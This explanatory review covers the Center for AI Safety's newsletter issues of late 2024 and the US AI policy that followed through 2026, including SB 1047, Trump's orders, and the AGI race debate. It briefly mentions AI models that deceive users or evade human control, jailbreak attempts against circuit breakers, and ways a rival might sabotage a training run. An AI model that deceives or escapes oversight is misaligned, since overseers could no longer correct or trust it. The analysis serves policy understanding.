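# The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, October to December 2024

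## What did the newsletter publish in the last three months of 2024?

The AI Safety Newsletter is a free bulletin from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit that aims "to reduce societal-scale risks from AI". CAIS does research, gives other researchers computing power and training, and lobbies through the CAIS Action Fund. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, directs CAIS. The newsletter is for people with no technical background. A typical news issue has two or three short stories, a summary of a chapter from CAIS's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, and a list of links to other news about governments and companies.

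Hendrycks shares the byline with a small team. In the copies of the *AI Safety Newsletter* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, Corin Katzke is listed on all three of the quarter's news issues, and Julius Simonelli, Alexa Pan and Andrew Zeng on two each. According to the newsletter's entry in Reletter, a newsletter directory, Katzke is an AI governance researcher and Zeng is a policy researcher and student at Stanford.

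In October 2024, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) thanked "more than 20,000" subscribers at the end of *AI Safety Newsletter #42*. In December, CAIS reported more than 24,000 subscribers in *AISN #45* and wrote that the number had tripled during the year, which implies about 8,000 at the start of 2024.

| Issue | Date (2024) | Main stories | Textbook chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1 October | Veto of California's SB 1047; OpenAI's o1 | Governance |
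| 43 | 28 October | National Security Memorandum on AI; jobs; Nobel prizes | None |
| 44 | 19 November | Trump's circle on AI safety; ChatBIT; Big Sleep | Complex systems |
| 45 | 19 December | CAIS's own year in review | None |

### The veto of SB 1047

Issue 42 came out two days after California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047. The writers called the bill the most ambitious attempt so far to regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. They wrote that it would have required developers to test these models for hazardous capabilities and take steps against catastrophic risks.

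The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) is much more specific. It would have applied only to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million, and to versions of those models retrained at a cost above $10 million. Before training began, the developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". That term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that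 would be a serious crime if a person did it. Harm from information the model provided did not count if an ordinary person could reasonably find that information elsewhere.

The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It would have required an outside audit every year from 2026, and a report to the state's attorney general within 72 hours of a safety incident. If a violation caused injury or an imminent threat to the public, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. The bill also protected whistleblowers and provided for a public computing cluster, CalCompute. It had passed by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial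 Intelligence Models Act*.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the threshold. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used, so a large model doing something trivial would face the same strict standards as one making critical decisions. The bill partly addressed the first complaint, since a state agency would have updated the computing threshold every year from 2027. But the agency could not have lowered the $100 million floor, so Newsom was right on the narrow point that a dangerous model costing less would have stayed outside the law. The newsletter's writers did not discuss this argument, although the textbook chapter they summarised in the same issue recommends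 governing AI through computing power, which, unlike data and algorithms, is physical and easy to count.

Issue 42 quoted both of Newsom's criticisms fairly but left out how much he conceded. He agreed with the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. "Safety protocols must be adopted," he wrote, and he accepted that a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did nothing. A subscriber who read only that issue would have thought he opposed regulation more firmly than his letter shows.

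The writers also noted that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen celebrated the veto, as did Reid Hoffman and Ron Conway, two large donors to Newsom who had invested in AI companies. Friedland (2024), writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that observers saw lobbying by technology and venture capital firms, and opposition from California's members of Congress, as key factors in the decision. The industry was divided over the bill. Anthropic and Elon Musk supported it after amendments, while OpenAI thought regulation should be left to the federal government.

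The newsletter reported Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047, a bill that the CAIS Action Fund had sponsored with Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The writers disclosed the sponsorship in brackets at the end of their first paragraph on the veto. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, the Action Fund's Nathan Calvin called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety". Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers.

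The issue's other long story was about o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

### The National Security Memorandum

President Biden signed the first National Security Memorandum on AI on 24 October 2024, and four days later it was the lead story in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #43*. The memorandum ordered federal agencies to bring AI into military and intelligence work, protect American AI companies from foreign spies, and test how dangerous new models might be. It assigned much of the testing to the US AI Safety Institute, a small body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which became the government's main point of contact for AI developers.

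The newsletter listed what the institute "must" do, starting with testing at least two frontier models within 180 days. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is weaker. It says the institute "shall pursue voluntary preliminary testing" of at least two models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation". No company had to hand over anything, so the institute could have met the requirement by trying, even if every developer had refused.

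Biden wanted the tests to assess whether a model could aid cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts on its own, or automate the development of other models with these abilities. The Department of Energy was to run separate tests for nuclear and radiological risks, and the National Security Agency was to run classified tests for cyber threats. The 180 days ran out in April 2025, three months into the next presidency, so the winner of the November election would decide how seriously to take the deadline. Lack of money was a more immediate problem. Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET counted eight deliverables assigned wholly or partly to an institute that "lacks significant funding and staff".

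Issue 43 did not mention either difficulty, or CAIS's own interest in the institute. The Action Fund lobbied Congress for the institute during 2024, and in issue 45 CAIS listed $10 million in funding for it among its successes.

A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), barred agencies from nine uses of AI. The writers listed four:

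- profiling people solely for exercising their constitutional rights;
- making final decisions on a person's immigration status;
- issuing intelligence reports based only on AI output without a clear warning;
- taking the human out of steps critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

Three of the other five concerned civil liberties: unlawfully suppressing free speech or access to a lawyer, unlawfully disadvantaging people by race, sex, religion or similar traits, and inferring such traits from biometric data alone. A fourth barred agencies from reading people's emotions without a lawful and justified reason. The fifth is the most important omission because it concerned ordinary warfare. Agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only if they had tested the system rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates. A separate Pentagon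 directive covered weapons that select targets by themselves.

In June 2026 President Trump rescinded and replaced the memorandum and its associated guidance through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), he did so because the earlier memorandum had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

The issue's second story collected recent work on AI and jobs. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, used OpenAI's estimates to calculate that generative AI could disrupt at least half the tasks of more than 30% of American workers, and at least a tenth of the tasks of 85%. "Disrupt" includes helping workers as well as replacing them. Brookings assumed AI no better than GPT-4, so the newsletter's writers expected larger effects. They also described a Cambridge experiment with 344 participants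 in a simulated car industry, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o beat the top human players on nearly every measure but coped badly with sudden market collapses. The writers claimed in a heading that GPT-4o can outperform human chief executives "in some respects" and concluded that AI might automate parts of the job, though a game is weak evidence for that.

The third story was about the Nobel prizes. Geoffrey Hinton shared the physics prize with John Hopfield for work on neural networks, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind won a share of the chemistry prize for AlphaFold2, which predicts the structure of proteins. The writers were most interested in how Hinton used the attention. He spent much of his time with the press warning about loss of control over advanced AI, and they hoped the prize would make people listen.

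### ChatBIT and Big Sleep

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #44* appeared two weeks after the presidential election and opened by reviewing what people around Donald Trump had said about AI. Its next two stories were about AI systems with military or security uses, and the writers claimed more than their evidence supported in both.

The first report, from Reuters, was that researchers at the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science had further trained Llama 13B, a Meta language model with 13 billion parameters, on 100,000 records of military dialogue. They called the result ChatBIT and intended it for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. They said it performed about 90% as well as GPT-4 but didn't explain how they had measured this. Llama is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Meta replied that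 its terms forbade military use. Three days later it opened Llama to American defence work, a change that the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, also recorded.

The writers argued that Meta cannot enforce its terms once the model is on other people's computers, so it is prudent to assume that adversaries will use any open-weight model. They concluded that developers should not release the weights of models that begin to have military-relevant capabilities.

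The first half of this argument is hard to dispute, and ChatBIT is an example of it. The conclusion also assumes that keeping the weights private would deny an adversary something it could not get elsewhere, which ChatBIT does not show. It was a small model with a modest amount of extra training and an unexplained score. The writers also mentioned, in the same issue's list of links, that two Chinese developers, Tencent and Qwen, had just produced very capable open-weight models. A Chinese military laboratory without Llama could have started from either. The argument is much stronger for a model well ahead of anything already public. CAIS's own position was also more qualified than it appears in issue 44. A month later, in issue 45, it described its research on safeguards that users cannot remove from open-weight models, and wrote that such models can help prevent a concentration of power.

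The Big Sleep story is easier to check because it came from a Google announcement. Big Sleep is an AI agent from Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team of security researchers. It uses a language model with a code browser, a debugger and a place to run test programs, and it searches software for flaws roughly as a human researcher would. In October 2024 it found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. The flaw was a stack buffer underflow, in which a program accesses memory just before the start of the block set aside for it. Attackers can sometimes use this kind of error to take control. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the same day, before it reached an official release.

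According to issue 44, this was the first time an AI system had discovered a real-world "zero-day", a flaw unknown to the software's makers. Google Project Zero (2024) claimed only the "first public example" of an AI agent finding an exploitable memory-safety error in widely used software. ITPro's *Google's Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability* reported Google's acknowledgement that other AI tools had already found other kinds of flaws, so the issue's claim was wrong by Google's own account.

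A commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, disputed even the narrower claim. Google's post credited Team Atlanta, a group in a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, with finding an earlier error in SQLite, and the commenter argued that everything in Google's claim to a "first" applied to that discovery too. Team Atlanta's bug was a null-pointer dereference, in which a program tries to use a memory address that points to nothing. Such errors usually do no more than crash the program, so the dispute is over whether the bug counts as "exploitable".

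The writers also inferred that AI could now surpass people at some cybersecurity tasks and warned that attackers could use similar systems. One bug that conventional testing had missed was weak evidence for the inference, but later events have borne out the general point. In 2025 Google Cloud reported that Big Sleep, using threat intelligence, had helped identify another SQLite flaw known only to attackers, and that Google had stopped the attack before it began. By 2026 concern had shifted to the use of AI in attacks. Klare (2026) recounted in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos was so good at finding flaws in existing code that the company and the Trump administration at first tried to restrict access to it.

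### The year in review

Issue 45 had no news stories. It was a report to supporters that ended with a request for donations, and it is useful mainly as a record of what CAIS did in 2024. CAIS described "circuit breakers", a method that interrupts a model when it starts to produce dangerous output. In a competition with cash prizes, it took twenty thousand attempts to get past them. CAIS had also built a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking. Another paper, on "safetywashing", argued that many supposed safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability. CAIS's computing cluster supported 77 papers by other researchers, and 240 people took its online course. Under advocacy, CAIS again discussed SB 1047, gave a long list of the bill's supporters, and said it was "ultimately vetoed".

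The December issue was devoted to this review, so issue 44 was the last of the year to carry news, and the newsletter narrowly missed three events that matter later. On 19 November, the day issue 44 came out, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published a report calling for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across all mental tasks. The international network of AI safety institutes first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November, seven weeks after issue 42 gave the meeting a one-line notice. OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December, the day after issue 45.

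## What did the newsletter expect of the Trump administration, and what happened?

Issue 44's lead story, "The Trump Circle on AI Safety", is barely a page long. The Center for AI Safety's only forecast in it was that Donald Trump would likely repeal President Biden's executive order on AI immediately, as part of a significant change in the government's approach to AI safety. The rest of the story argues for some optimism, quoting remarks to support the Center's view that "some of Trump's circle appear to take AI safety seriously".

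### Biden's executive order

The newsletter did not explain what the order did, so a newcomer could not have told how much its repeal would matter. Biden signed it on 30 October 2023. Its main safety provision (Federal Register, 2023) used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to require companies to report to the government on "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models that could, for example, help a non-expert make a biological weapon, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception.

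A developer had to describe any training under way or planned, how it protected the model's weights from theft, and how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, this applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in SB 1047. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. The order also required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines for red-team tests within 270 days.

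These provisions gave the government no power to stop a release. Until NIST had written its guidelines, a company had to report only the tests it had run. They were much milder than SB 1047, which would have barred some releases. But the reporting was compulsory, whereas the review scheme Trump set up in 2026 is voluntary.

### The case for optimism

The writers cited Elon Musk's support for SB 1047 and remarks by six other people.

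| Person | Position in November 2024 | What issue 44 cited | Later government post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Trump's most prominent backer in technology | Support for SB 1047 | Led the Department of Government Efficiency until May 2025 |
| Robert F. Kennedy Jr | Pick for health secretary | Called for treaties on "very frightening" AI | Health secretary from February 2025 |
| Tulsi Gabbard | Pick for director of national intelligence | Warned of AI "being weaponized" in a race without winners | Director from February 2025; resigned effective 30 June 2026 |
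| Mike Waltz | Pick for national security adviser | Wanted "some regulatory structure" before an AI "breakout" | National security adviser until May 2025, then UN ambassador |
| Vivek Ramaswamy | Co-head of the planned efficiency department | Said developers should be liable for harm to others | Left in January 2025 |
| Tucker Carlson | Broadcaster | Said that if AI is bad for people, "we should strangle it in its crib" | None |
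| Ivanka Trump | Trump's daughter | Tweeted about the risks of AGI | None |

The newsletter said it had gathered "some promising perspectives", a fair description, since its list included nothing discouraging. The list did not show whether these views were common or rare among the people around Trump. Its most important omission is JD Vance, the vice-president-elect. The Center for AI Policy's *The AI Safety Landscape Under a New Donald Trump Administration* (2024), published twelve days earlier, describes Vance as a supporter of open-source AI who worried that big AI companies would capture their regulators. The list also omits Marc Andreessen, although issue 42 had reported his delight at the veto of SB 1047.

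The remarks are also weak evidence about policy. Most came from interviews, and the quotation from Waltz omits words in three places, though it is only just over twenty words long. Someone who opposed all safety rules could agree with Ramaswamy about liability, because courts would act only after the harm was done. Waltz was the only one of the seven in line for a post with clear influence over how the government dealt with AI developers. The best evidence on the list was Musk's support for a bill that much of his own industry opposed.

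The claim is true as worded, since some of these people did appear to take AI safety seriously. But the story was useful to readers only if those views were likely to affect what the government did, and the newsletter gave no reason to think they were. CAIS lobbies in Washington and had good reason to start on friendly terms with a new administration, which may explain the tone.

### The disclosure dispute

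One reader commented under the issue that the writers should have disclosed that Dan Hendrycks, CAIS's director, advised Musk's AI company, xAI. The reader called Musk arguably the most important member of Trump's transition team, and said he had an AI business to protect and had shown interest in deregulation.

Hendrycks did have an advisory role at xAI. Six days before issue 44, Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, reported that he had advised Musk on safety since xAI began in 2023. xAI paid him $1 a year and he held no equity. He had just taken a similar role at Scale AI, a company that labels training data, for $12 a year. CAIS had not hidden the xAI position, since its website lists a news report about it from The Verge, Peters and Roth (2023), *Dan Hendrycks appointed to advise Musk's xAI*. He still held the role in April 2025, according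 to his contributor profile from SCAI, *Dan Hendrycks* (2025). No reply from CAIS appears beneath the reader's comment.

The objection is weak as a complaint about money, because Hendrycks had almost nothing to gain from a dollar a year and no shares, but it is stronger as a complaint about loyalty. The newsletter called Musk the most prominent AI safety advocate close to Trump, and its list of links added that he "cares about AI safety", while CAIS's own director was advising him on the subject. Issue 42 had disclosed CAIS's part in SB 1047 in brackets, and a similar note here would have taken one line. Hendrycks had also faced a similar complaint only months before. Goldman recounted that critics of SB 1047 had attacked Hendrycks's investment in Gray Swan AI, which makes tools for auditing AI models, and that he had promised to sell it.

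### A bleaker forecast from the same month

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that favours mandatory safety audits, also expected Trump to repeal Biden's order. Trump had pledged to do it and the Republican platform had promised it, so the repeal was easy to predict. The Center for AI Policy expected it to be followed by minimal federal oversight, voluntary commitments by companies in place of government standards, more regulation by the states and other countries, and a focus on competition with China. It thought Trump's allies in technology, such as Vance, Andreessen and the investor Peter Thiel, would push in this direction, with Musk as "one important exception".

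Most of this was a good guide to 2025, but the prediction about the states was half right. California passed SB 53, but the administration then tried to limit AI regulation in other states. In a December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Trump told agencies to consider withholding some grants from states whose AI laws conflicted with federal policy. His officials also pressed Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon safety bills, according to an Axios report cited in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The Center for AI Policy did not foresee that resistance or the federal government's renewed interest in testing models.

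### Who made the policy in 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, as he later confirmed to Congress in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), so the newsletter's one forecast was exactly right. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #46* called the repeal the administration's most significant official action on AI so far. Musk, the most prominent safety advocate on the list, was already at odds with Trump's plans for AI. The same issue reported that he had publicly claimed that the backers of Stargate, the $500 billion infrastructure venture Trump had just announced, did not have the money.

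Three days after the repeal, Trump ordered his staff to write an AI Action Plan within 180 days. The order (Federal Register, 2025) also required his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser, Waltz, to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, including its safety measures. Waltz was the only person on the newsletter's list with formal authority over AI policy. He lost his job as national security adviser in May, before the plan was finished.

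The other two advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, were not on the list. The writers could hardly have included Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Trump did not name until December 2024. Kratsios, Trump's former chief technology officer, was easier to foresee. Goldman had mentioned a Politico report that Kratsios was working on technology policy for the transition, and he was then managing director of Scale AI, which Hendrycks had just joined as an adviser. In later remarks on safety quoted by Platformer, Sacks complained of a "doomer industrial complex" and Kratsios of a "general atmosphere of fear" in international efforts to govern AI.

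Vance set the public tone at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, when he said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Companies adjusted quickly. *AI Safety Newsletter #50* noted that OpenAI had avoided the term "AI safety" altogether in its advice on the Action Plan, and attributed this to the administration's rejection of such language. By then the newsletter had dropped the hopeful tone of issue 44.

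The plan came out in July 2025. According to the government website *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the plan's three pillars are faster innovation, more AI infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, all meant to help win a race for "global dominance".

### The change after Claude Mythos

The administration's attitude shifted in spring 2026, after Anthropic produced Claude Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws. Anthropic gave about 50 companies access, and the White House opposed its plan to expand access to 120. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government test their models before release. According to Platformer, Trump was reviving an idea from the Biden years that his own officials had mocked.

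The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* reported that Trump left a summit in Beijing in May saying he and President Xi Jinping had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". China then agreed to a "dialogue" on AI. This is the closest events have come to the treaties Kennedy wanted, though it still falls far short of them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks were possible only because the United States was ahead.

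On 21 May, Trump was due to sign an order on testing. Under the draft, companies could have given national security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. He cancelled the ceremony that morning, while some invited executives were on their way to Washington. He told reporters that he did not want to interfere with America's lead over China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, described a last-minute campaign by Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Sacks had left his White House post in March but still attended briefings. He reportedly told Trump that voluntary vetting would work as a licensing system in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory.

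Musk's role matters because he was the newsletter's leading example. Semafor also reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that he had helped persuade the White House to drop the order. Musk called this false, writing that he did not know what was in the order and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign it. No public record shows which account is right. Even if Semafor's report is true, it would not make him an opponent of all oversight, because his company had agreed to government testing only weeks earlier.

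Trump's supporters were divided. Kahn reported that more than 60 of them, including former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, had signed a letter urging the government to test and approve powerful models before release. In a Future of Life Institute poll of Republican voters, 79% wanted government testing and 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threatened national security. The institute campaigns on AI risk, so its figures deserve some caution, but Kahn noted that other polls had also found that most Republicans feared AI's effect on jobs.

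Less than two weeks after the cancellation, on 2 June, Trump signed a weaker version. In the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the main steps are these:

- The National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
- Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
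- The government helps to choose those partners, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order prohibits using these provisions to create any mandatory licence or approval. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), the shorter window and the ban on licensing are more favourable to industry.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) called the order a "fundamental shift" from a hands-off approach. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) stressed continuity, because the government was still relying on voluntary tests and partnerships. It also described a continuing move away from safety, such as making models follow human values, and towards security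 against attacks. The report is more convincing about the formal rules, because a developer can decline to take part, and a model that deceived its users but was poor at hacking might never qualify for review. But the administration has also acted more forcefully outside those rules. According to the same report, it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

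The government did come to take at least one kind of AI risk seriously, as issue 44 had hoped, but the people on the list had little to do with it. Bessent led much of the response to Mythos. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* names Kratsios, staff secretary Will Scharf and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as the officials who briefed Sacks on the draft. Waltz and Ramaswamy had left their posts long before. The June order gives Kennedy's health department no task. Gabbard announced the day after the cancelled ceremony that she was resigning because of her husband's cancer, according to the Associated Press' *Tulsi Gabbard resigns as Trump's national intelligence director* (2026). The newsletter later wrote, in issue 73, that advances in AI appeared to have forced the change.

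### Autumn 2026

On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House. He also announced a voluntary accord with AI companies. At the event, Vance again favoured working with the companies over regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

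On 4 October Trump created a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate federal work on AI. Its leader, Jay Clayton, succeeded Gabbard as director of national intelligence, so that office now has a central role in AI policy. The other members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026) described the accord as an arrangement for companies to police themselves.

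## What became of the AGI "Manhattan Project" proposal and the network of AI safety institutes?

On 19 November 2024, the day issue 44 came out, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) called for a national race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Over the next two days, the new network of AI safety institutes met in San Francisco to discuss joint testing of AI models. None of the newsletter's four issues that quarter reported the Commission's proposal, and they mentioned the meeting only in a brief advance notice in issue 42.

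### The Commission's recommendation

Congress set up the Commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects American security. It holds hearings and makes recommendations, but nobody has to act on them. All twelve commissioners voted to approve the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which contained 32 recommendations. They voted on the report as a whole, so the vote does not show how many commissioners were enthusiastic about AGI. But they agreed to include the AGI proposal among the ten most important recommendations, and listed it first.

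The Commission wanted Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

It asked Congress for two measures. One was authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the money to pay for them. A company could then build knowing it had several years of government business, instead of waiting for each annual budget.

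The other was a "DX rating" for supplies an AI project needs, such as chips and electrical equipment. Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, most military orders carry a "DO" rating, which puts them ahead of ordinary commercial orders. The Pentagon reserves DX for programmes of the highest national urgency, and DX orders go ahead of DO orders too. If a manufacturer had promised its next batch of transformers to a hospital, and an AI data centre then placed a DX order that only that batch could fill, the manufacturer would have to supply the data centre first.

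The recommendation had no budget or timetable, and it did not mention how anyone would keep the finished system under control.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to his colleagues, defended it in a February 2025 interview with Axios. He thought that everyone in the field was heading towards AGI and that the United States had to get there first. The government would do this through contracts with industry, as it had for the atomic bomb and the Moon landings. When the interviewer asked about losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government. His answer did not address whether anyone could control it.

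Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, argued from history that countries which are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power, Tong reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (Reuters). He added, "China is racing towards AGI." Helberg was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to governments.

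### The evidence about China

The same day, the journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the Commission had offered no evidence for Helberg's claim. He found only a handful of references to AGI in the report's 793 pages, all in passages recommending that America race for it. China's 2017 AI plan set a goal of leading the world by 2030, but its target was an industry worth about 1 trillion yuan. Lovely thinks that looks like ordinary industrial growth rather than a bid for AGI.

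The Commission's own findings give him some support. It judged that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models, and that China was having "mixed success" in important parts of the competition. These findings make it harder to see why the matter was urgent enough for a wartime programme, although a country can race from behind.

Kuiken's version of the argument needs less evidence than Helberg's. He told the other commissioners to assume that China might surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies for a warning. Two months after the report, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's o1, so he was right to expect surprises. But R1 showed only that a Chinese company could build a strong model quickly, not that the Chinese state had an AGI programme. Precaution also carries a risk, because announcing an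 American race to AGI would give China a good reason to start such a programme.

Lovely had two smaller complaints. One was that the definition of AGI sets two different standards, being as good as people at everything and surpassing the best of them. A system could meet the first without meeting the second, so a programme aiming only for the first might finish years earlier. The other complaint was about technical mistakes, including repeated references to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and a description of OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model".

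One reader replied that someone can get such details wrong and still be right that AGI would matter enormously. That seems correct, but the mistakes suggest that no specialist checked the draft, which is a poor sign in a report whose leading proposal was about AI. The missing evidence about China is a more serious problem.

### Would a race invite sabotage?

Lovely's objections don't settle whether a race would be wise if China really were competing. Two papers, both connected to the newsletter, argued that it would not be.

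Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, criticised the Commission's proposal by name. Hendrycks, CAIS's director, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI. Their subject is superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, and their argument runs as follows:

1. A country with superintelligence might be able to find its rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or shoot down whatever the rival fired. The rival could then no longer protect itself by threatening nuclear retaliation.
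2. If the United States built such a system and kept control of it, China would be at its mercy. If the United States lost control of it, China would be in danger along with everyone else. China therefore has reason to stop the project in either case.
3. China has ways to stop it. Insiders could tamper with the training data, and hackers could quietly spoil a training run or attack a data centre's cooling and power. Missiles are a last resort. Putting the data centre deep underground would make construction take three to five times as long, raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still leave it open to hackers and insiders.
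4. China would therefore probably act before the project was complete, and an American government that understood this would not start.

"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The paper also argues that a race makes governments reckless. In 1945 the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. The paper suggests that officials afraid of losing an AI race might accept a chance of disaster above 10%.

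The weak point is that they imagine the project as top researchers in a desert compound that satellites can easily watch. The Commission instead proposed contracts with existing companies, whose data centres are scattered and also run everyday services. China would find it harder to identify the right target, and an attack would do more damage to ordinary users.

The argument also applies to private companies, which *Superintelligence Strategy* says are already running several "AI Manhattan Projects" of their own. The newsletter summarised the Center for AI Safety paper in issue 49, where a reader, drawing partly on the writer Robert Wright, asked why America's rivals had apparently not begun sabotage if it was rational. The rivals may have doubted that superintelligence was close, or expected to steal it. Either explanation would make MAIM less automatic than the paper suggests.

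Katzke and Futerman (2024) had reached a similar conclusion three months earlier in *The Manhattan Trap*. They grant the racers' two main assumptions, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. They then argue that, under those assumptions, racing is a mistake.

They argue that the advantage would be decisive only if AI's military power jumped suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and only if it could defeat nuclear deterrence. A rival who saw this coming might prefer a limited attack on data centres or chip factories to permanent defeat. The United States could avoid such an attack only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, if it kept a vast project secret, or if the rivals expected to win. But advocates of a race assume that rivals do understand the stakes, a project that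 large is unlikely to stay secret, and rivals who expect to win are close enough that the United States might lose.

A country that got past this danger would still face others. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its makers if they lost control of it, which would be most likely during a sudden jump in ability. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have so much power at home that American democracy might not survive.

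Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a "trust dilemma", in which each side would rather that neither raced, and races only because it expects the other to. This differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, inspections that let each country check on the other could be enough to prevent a race. Hendrycks and colleagues are less hopeful about agreements, and think governments would break them unless they were backed by verification and a threat of force.

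Both papers are more convincing about superintelligence than about AGI, which is what the Commission proposed to build. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a country might gain from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, in which case being first would matter less. Their arguments apply fully to the Commission's plan only if AGI would soon lead to superintelligence. The Commission comes close to assuming this when it defines AGI as systems that surpass the best human minds at every task.

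The debate has continued. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites both papers, along with critics of MAIM, and warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

Katzke also wrote regularly for the newsletter. His paper is dated December 2024, so at least one member of the team was thinking carefully about the Commission's proposal within weeks of its publication. The Center for AI Safety linked to the paper in issue 46 with a one-sentence summary that didn't mention the Commission or Katzke's part in the paper.

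### What Congress and the president did

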